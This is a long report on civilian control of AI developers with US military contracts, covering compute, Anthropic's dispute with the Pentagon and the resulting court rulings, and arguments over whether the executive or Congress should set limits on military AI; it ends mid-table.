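# Civilian oversight of AI developers that hold military contracts and large compute

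## Who the companies are, what they sell to armed forces, and why control is difficult

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American ones that matter most for military purposes are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns. All four have signed agreements with the US Defense Department, sell to the general public, and use some of the world's largest computing facilities. Democracies have long experience in keeping armies under the control of elected civilians, but a less consistent record of controlling the firms that arm them. Whether any of that experience applies to an AI developer depends a good deal on what the company makes and what it needs to make it.

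### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, code and images through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to gradually improve the output. The trained weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

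Most leading developers therefore guard their weights and sell access. The customer sends a request to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and gets an answer back. Other developers publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, warns that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily. An army that holds a model's weights can keep using it if the supplier withdraws, because the supplier can no longer switch it off.

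Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer needs to train and run a model. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve its users, who number around a billion.

The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold every year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the normal unit at the frontier, costs three to five billion dollars. The same paper also reports that better algorithms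 halve the compute needed for any fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. Last year's capabilities therefore quickly become cheaper to reproduce, but almost no one can afford to develop the most advanced systems.

A company can develop leading AI models without owning much compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud provider. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which also competes with it.

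### What the US military has bought

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the department could pay far less. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not say which missions these workflows would serve.

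In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use. Google's Gemini came first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined at the end of August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. (Vincent also explains a point of naming: the Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, but only an act of Congress can change the name officially.)

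Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified network, as Valinsky reported in *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. Then Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

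On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its secret and more highly classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement gives no dollar amounts. Some of the eight companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, according to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its entry on the list referred to the agreement it had signed earlier in the year, and that a source familiar with Nvidia's deal said it covers the company's Nemotron models and not its chips.

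The nine companies in the two rounds do rather different things:

| Company | July 2025 award | May 2026 agreement | Trains models | Rents out compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200m | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Up to $200m | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Up to $200m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $200m, as xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, including to Anthropic and Google |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes, less advanced | Yes |
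| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes, less advanced | Yes |
| Oracle | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | Mainly sells chips |
| Reflection | No | Yes | None released by May 2026 | No |

It is unclear whether Oracle builds its own AI models. TechSpot describes it as a model builder as well as a cloud company, but Epoch AI finds in-house model labs only at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and says that Oracle's chips mainly serve cloud customers. Epoch AI's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

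The War Department calls all eight companies on its May list "leading frontier" companies, which overstates the standing of some. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are among the five top developers whose compute Epoch AI tracks. The difference has some practical importance, because a ministry that falls out with a model developer has to find another model, while one that falls out with a cloud company may lose the computers that run several models at once.

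### The chain of delegation

Representative government works by delegation. Voters choose a legislature and, in a presidential system such as the American one, a president. The legislature makes the laws and passes appropriations, the laws that permit the government to spend money for a stated purpose. The president and the officials he appoints run the defence ministry, and the ministry hires a contractor. In short:

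voters → Congress and the president → Defense Department → contractor

At every link in the chain, a principal hands a task to an agent who will end up knowing more about it than the principal does. Principals protect themselves in much the same way at each link, by finding out what the agent did and replacing or punishing the agent if the agent acted wrongly. If one link lacks that protection, the voters at the far end of the chain lose it too, even if every other link has it.

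With AI, the chain between voters and military suppliers tends to get longer at the supplier's end. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government mostly doesn't deal directly with model developers, because cleared defence contractors build the finished systems. For example, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recounts that in late 2024 Anthropic teamed up with Palantir, a defence software company, to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud. The chain from a voter to the model ran through Congress and the president, then the department, then Palantir, then Anthropic, and the model itself ran on Amazon's machines.

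*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people lose control of AI in this way, giving it away one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to refuse. It defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping it still helps, and who must answer for it if they fail to. The paper is about AI companies and the people who check them, but its test also fits a defence ministry reasonably well. The test suggests that the length of a chain of delegation matters less than whether every principal can see and stop the next agent, since one who can't is enough to make even a short chain fail.

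The government also consists of several principals, so a contractor can lose favour with one and keep selling to the others. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in October 2026, while the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was still in force, the company agreed to discount Claude for federal civilian agencies, Congress, the courts and state and local governments. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model despite the ban.

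### Why an AI developer is not an ordinary arms maker

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's terms were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", as quoted in Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. The comparison is clearly persuasive as a claim about who should choose targets, but it describes the supplier poorly.

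A student and a staff officer may well be using closely related AI models, whereas an airline that buys from Boeing cannot buy its fighter jets. The models' training may still differ. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military might not be trained on the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 award is 0.4% of that. A buyer that small has limited influence over the rest of the company's business. The figure may understate the military's weight, since nobody has published what the department pays under the May agreements, and Valinsky describes companies competing for a large sum for AI and cyber operations in the 2025 budget law. Still, an arms maker whose main customer is the defence ministry has far more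 to lose from displeasing it.

Control is also difficult because AI products change quickly. "Every month this industry changes — maybe every week", the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael told reporters, as quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A legislature that approves funding once a year will often be approving a product that its supplier has already replaced. The military's vetting used to take 18 months or longer, and newer AI companies say that it now takes less than three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Faster vetting reduces the lag but may be less thorough. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* identifies the risk that, even after a sale, a supplier's updates, usage policies or withdrawal of service could change what a military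 is practically able to decide.

Armed forces can also move away from a model quickly. Michael said that roughly 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 2026, about six months after the designation. An air force could not replace its fighters in that time. The figure is the department's own and doesn't measure how well the substitutes perform, but it suggests that armed forces can depend less on any single model than on a weapon.

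Knowledge is the hardest of the differences to deal with. A defence ministry employs test pilots and engineers who can take an aircraft apart, but it has much less information about an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers have reasons to withhold information and that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Even the developers understand the inner workings poorly. The Pentagon has so far relied partly on the sellers for information. Contract papers in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that, under the July 2025 agreements, the companies brief the department on the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest.

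But the ministry knows things about the model's use that the developer doesn't. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know. Hundreds of Google employees warned their own chief executive in a letter that harmful use could happen without their knowledge because the work is classified. Legislators are supposed to supervise the ministry, but they may lack both the developer's knowledge of the model and the ministry's knowledge of how it is used.

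### Three meanings of "control"

People who argue about controlling AI companies are often arguing about different things.

One kind of control is over which targets and which surveillance the military uses the model for, and with how much human judgement. Hegseth and Anthropic fought over this. An "any lawful use" term gives this control to the government by letting it use a model for everything the law permits. OpenAI takes a middle position, at least on paper. In its July 2026 principles, it rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and describes the role of companies as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The word "alone" leaves the company some share in the decision.

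Another is control of what the company builds. Governments have a little of this control as customers. In new guidance, the Defense Department tells contracting officers to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into AI contracts, and includes a provision giving a contractor 15 business days to respond to notice of an output that seems to break those principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. These terms cover the behaviour of a product the company sells, but not larger choices such as whether to train a more capable model, or how fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that with most developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish about those choices but cannot stop them.

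The last is control of the company's own power, which comes from its money, the scarce computing capacity it holds, the billion people who use its products daily, and the government's reliance on what the company's staff know. A developer could obey every Pentagon instruction and still have more power than voters agreed to give it.

Achieving one of these kinds of control doesn't achieve the others. For example, an "any lawful use" term doesn't limit a company's size, and breaking up a company would reduce its power without changing the army's choice of targets. A proposal for "civilian control of AI" therefore needs to specify which kind of control, and doing so makes many of the disagreements look smaller.

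Democracies have mainly controlled their armies through money, appointments and ownership, and each of these levers has a possible counterpart for a company. The legislature can refuse an appropriation or attach conditions to it. In the United States, the president and the Senate choose the senior officers and the civilians above them, while a company's directors and shareholders choose its managers. The difference in ownership is greater, because the state owns the army's weapons and bases, whereas the developer owns the model weights and someone else often owns the data centres. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its machines, so the US government would still be renting them if it bought the company.

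## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best evidence so far of what a democratic government can do to an AI supplier that refuses its terms. It began over two clauses in a usage policy and led to cases in two courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes. The fullest account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Lin ruled for Anthropic, and her characterisations tend to favour the company, but neither side disputed most of the events she describes.

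### How the talks broke down

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 that policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills targets without a human decision. The department seems not to have objected to these two limits at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both were in force.

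In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for the GenAI.mil platform. The department now wanted an "any lawful use" term for itself and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include such a term.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about weapons and surveillance by email for three months with Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. He also thought surveillance law was out of date, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing statutes do not address. Better models could eventually resolve his objection about weapons, but resolving the one about surveillance would require new legislation. Amodei offered several times to help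 the department move to another supplier.

Michael gave a different account of the talks, writing in an internal memo that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December, its leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Still, an officer who has to phone a supplier for permission during an operation would understandably call that a veto. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. The record doesn't show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

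Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

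At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting computers to Anthropic, since both also sell to the department.

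The paperwork came afterwards, beginning with a four-page memo from Michael, dated 2 March, that contains the government's entire rationale. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". The email is hard to reconcile with the memo, in which he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security two days earlier.

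### What Anthropic wanted and what OpenAI says it got

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon says the agreement covers "lawful operational use", but OpenAI's principles exclude nearly the same two uses as Anthropic's limits.

One possible explanation is that the limits are written in different places. Anthropic's were in a usage policy that the companies supplying Claude to the department had to accept, so a prohibited use would have breached their terms. A supplier's published principles bind the supplier, but they bind the customer only if the contract repeats them, and their effect then depends on the contract's wording. For instance, a clause that forbids autonomous weapons wherever the law requires human control adds almost nothing to a clause permitting all lawful uses, because using the weapons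 without that control would already be unlawful.

The wording matters most where the law is permissive or likely to change. If an agency may lawfully buy records that companies hold on millions of Americans, an "any lawful use" term lets it use a model to combine them into a profile of each person. A flat prohibition on mass surveillance would prevent this, even if Congress later loosened the law or the department's lawyers reinterpreted it. OpenAI's principles rule out directing autonomous weapons, but the word "directing" may also leave some room. A model that finds and ranks targets for another system to strike is arguably not "directing" a weapon, though it could be doing most of what worries people about autonomous weapons. Anthropic's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", sounds broader but is hardly precise either.

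Amodei wrote in an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information obtained, that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a rival, so the memo is better evidence of his opinion than of the contract's contents.

Anthropic had no means of enforcing its limits. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything. Anthropic therefore could not have known whether the department was breaking the policy, or stopped it from doing so. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The principle in dispute was whether a supplier may set such limits at all.

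### Two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws at once, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of Title 41, which define the term differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the definition in section 4713, and Lin's order gives the one in section 3252.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
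| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
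| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that foreign components could carry malicious code into military systems. The government normally has to warn a contractor and hear its reply before barring it from federal work. Section 3252 omits those steps, presumably because most of the expected targets were hostile foreigners with no constitutional right to them. Instead, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The government eventually conceded that neither section 3252 nor any other statute gave Hegseth the power to ban all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military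 contractors.

### The California case

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California it challenged the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three while the case continued. She expressly left the department free to stop using Claude and hire other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides then asked the appeals court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

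Her final judgment rests mainly on the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that bargaining over a contract isn't protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently.

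Lin rejected both arguments. The government had accepted the limits for two years while praising the product, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had risen. The government also told the court that it feared secret tampering whatever Anthropic signed. If so, signing would not have prevented the punishment, so the refusal to sign can't fully explain it.

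When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts apply a more lenient test from a line of cases that began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* in 1968. They weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its own operations. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision to end a contract, because they covered agencies with no military role and private deals with no government connection. She added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too, because the government had offered no evidence that national security required such broad measures.

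On due process, she found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard a reply before acting. This mattered because the department had misunderstood the product. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, leaving only the argument that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

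The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" as referring to covert attacks, which would not include a company openly arguing about its contract. Hegseth also skipped a required step by telling Congress that no less intrusive measure was available without discussing any. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

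Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, and lost the claim that the President's order exceeded his constitutional powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Judge Lin cancelled the designation, made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. A later National Law Review article, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, reports no further action in the California case.

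In early September, within days of losing in court, Michael posted on X that the department still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. His statement did not defy the court, because Lin's judgment did not affect the other designation.

### The D.C. Circuit case

The challenge to section 4713 went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during the Iran war. Anthropic, however, told the California court that the full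 set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The appeals judges agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on 19 May.

The judges upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His argument has some force from a commander's point of view, since a system that refuses an order in battle has failed, whatever its maker's reasons.

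The majority's use of the facts is less convincing. The government had abandoned its claim about installed models in this case too. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited earlier refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. In California the government had pointed to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Nothing in that record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the fix. A replacement model could behave differently from the last one, but the department tests each model before installing it and can reject it.

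Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the panel or the full court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

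For AI, that is only a mild exaggeration. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the definition probably covers them too, and they are protected mainly by not being in a dispute with the department. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the D.C. Circuit accepted those findings against Anthropic. The majority also excused procedural shortcomings, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. By that reasoning, the right to a hearing protects a company less when an official is more determined to exclude it.

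### What the two rulings permit

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, and a law about "any person" can cover an openly stated restriction that a law about adversaries does not. The courts disagree more about speech. Lin found that the government's measures were retaliation for criticism. The Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim, although Hegseth had made both designations on the same day after the same dispute.

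Together, the rulings let civilian agencies buy Claude and let military contractors do business with Anthropic outside their work for the department. The department may keep Claude off its own systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for it. Anthropic has therefore avoided the broadest penalties but lost the department as a customer.

Anthropic would probably have lost the Pentagon as a customer even if it had won in every court. A finding of retaliation limits how a government may punish a company for speaking, but it doesn't make the company's preferred terms legally binding. No court has held that the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic, renew its contract or accept its two limits, and Lin described the department as "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier. Neither court decided whether a model should carry out mass surveillance or control weapons, or whether companies,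 the executive or Congress should write the rules. Lin also left open whether Anthropic had any property right in its existing contracts.

The protection against punishment may be fragile. Much of Lin's evidence of motive came from officials who had announced their reasons on social media, and a more discreet administration could leave much less evidence. Lin noted that the department could enforce even an illegal boycott by quietly declining to hire firms that work with Anthropic. When she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

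Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse it, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, although three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

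There was little sign of a settlement either. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He now said that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. According to the California record, Anthropic's refusal was narrower, and it had offered to drop everything except the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

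## The case for government command, by the executive or by the legislature

The courts in Anthropic's case left open who should write the rules for military AI. Many people think the government obviously should, but they disagree about which part of it. Some would leave the decision to the president and the officials he appoints, acting within existing law. Others want Congress to pass new limits, because they think existing law has gaps and don't trust officials to fill them.

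### Elected leaders and unelected suppliers

The argument for executive command is mainly that the executive answers to voters. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, said in an interview that decisions about military AI should stay "in the hands of the people" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He thinks that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom they work with is asking for a "corporatocracy", in which executives have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". He takes this view whoever is in the White House.

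Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, made a similar case in The Washington Times (2026) three days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. He wrote that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to review target lists, and that nobody asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path. He argued that elected leaders and their appointees "answer to voters", while private contractors do not. The Pentagon wants to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

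There is also a practical argument, which is that if every supplier set its own limits, an officer would have to know which tasks each model refuses. Elly Rostoum writes in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that the government sees limits inside a model as a drag on speed and scale. Chinese firms are legally obliged to support the state's objectives, so a Chinese commander is unlikely to face the same problem.

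Luckey and Leamer seem to disagree about whether a company may refuse to sell to the government at all. Leamer accepts that it may, since he tells the Pentagon to find other suppliers if Silicon Valley is unwilling. Luckey says he would follow the government's decisions on whom he can sell to. He also criticised Google for its 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Taken to its conclusion, his view would leave a company little right to refuse the government as a customer.

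Leamer's version is easier to defend, but it weakens the complaint about vetoes. If a company may refuse a whole contract, it is hard to see why refusing two uses would usurp anyone's power, as long as the department can buy what the company won't provide from another supplier. The department couldn't easily do that while Claude was the only model on its classified network. A sole supplier's refusal comes close to a veto, but with several suppliers it is mostly an inconvenience.

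Both men have reasons to take the government's side. Anduril sells to the Pentagon, and Toh and Ayoub name it as one of two companies whose share of defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors. But both include Congress among the elected leaders they would obey. Leamer wrote that the debate about AI in war "belongs in Congress, in the executive branch and in the public square". Neither could consistently object to a statute limiting the military's use of AI. Their main disagreement with people who want Congress to act is over what should happen until it does.

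### Where the law is old or silent

A use of AI can be lawful because Congress considered and allowed it, or because Congress never considered it. The voters' representatives have clearly approved the use only in the first case.

Surveillance law often falls into the second case. Rostoum asks readers to imagine a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Because such linguists are rare, the agency would save this one for its most important targets. An AI model that handles every dialect removes that limit, and the agency can monitor each additional person at almost no extra cost. When analysts were scarce, legislators who wrote a surveillance law were in practice approving far less surveillance than the same words permit today.

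The data is also easier to get. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data and that the Coast Guard has bought a tool for analysing social media. They argue that much of the data agencies buy may include information about Americans that agencies should need a warrant to obtain. The agencies evidently read the law differently, and a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" term has no say in which reading is right.

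The most specific American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person could meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

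On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. The department wrote this limit and can waive it, so when it promises to use autonomous weapons only as the rules allow, it is partly promising to follow rules it controls. The laws of war still apply, but they don't specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon.

Defenders of the executive can fairly reply that governments routinely act under old, broadly worded laws, and that an army that needed fresh permission for every new tool would adopt very few. If Congress never considered whether an agency may use AI to build a profile of every American, it should do so, but the gap in the law doesn't give a company like Amodei's a mandate to decide in the meantime.

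Congress also had an early chance to side with suppliers. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from retaliating against technology companies that limit the use of their products. It failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). A party-line vote within weeks of the dispute is weak evidence of what voters want, but it makes it harder to claim that Congress quietly supported Anthropic.

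Secrecy is a bigger problem for the executive's case, because voters can punish only what they find out about. Toh and Ayoub write that Congress and the public often can't get even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, how well they work and whether their use follows the laws of war. The Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. It has also cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians, so officials themselves have less information. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but a briefing helps them only if they know what to ask and officials answer fully.

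A similar problem has come up outside the military. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House shared the outline of its process for reviewing frontier models with a handful of technology companies without publishing the details. The companies therefore knew more than voters did about how the government planned to check them. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the details.

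Companies can also gain influence by agreeing with the government. Toh and Ayoub find that industry leaders have a growing role in making policy on the purchase, testing and oversight of technology they profit from. A company that accepts every lawful use and helps write the testing rules may gain more power over the military than one that publicly refuses two uses. Luckey's warning about corporate control should apply to both kinds of company.

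Neither Luckey nor Leamer says what would change his mind. Their argument assumes that laws and elections restrain officials, so it would be much weaker if the public learned that the department's lawyers had approved a use of AI and Congress then voted overwhelmingly to forbid it. Evidence that officials had ignored a clear statute would weaken it even more. But if officials disclosed what they were doing and Congress left the law alone, it would be much more reasonable to treat "lawful" as "approved".

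### Putting the limits in statute

People who want Congress to decide argue that a statute can bind every supplier and every defense secretary until Congress changes it. A contract binds only the company that signs it, and the Pentagon can move to another supplier, as it did after the break with Anthropic. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive. Toh and Ayoub expect that the Trump administration may further weaken the Biden administration's rules on AI risk, which they already considered inadequate.

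Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said Congress "is behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI", as quoted in CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus urged Congress in October to put "robust guardrails" into the annual defence bill.

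Several Democratic senators wrote bills of their own in 2026. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* summarises the main ones, by Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff:

| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
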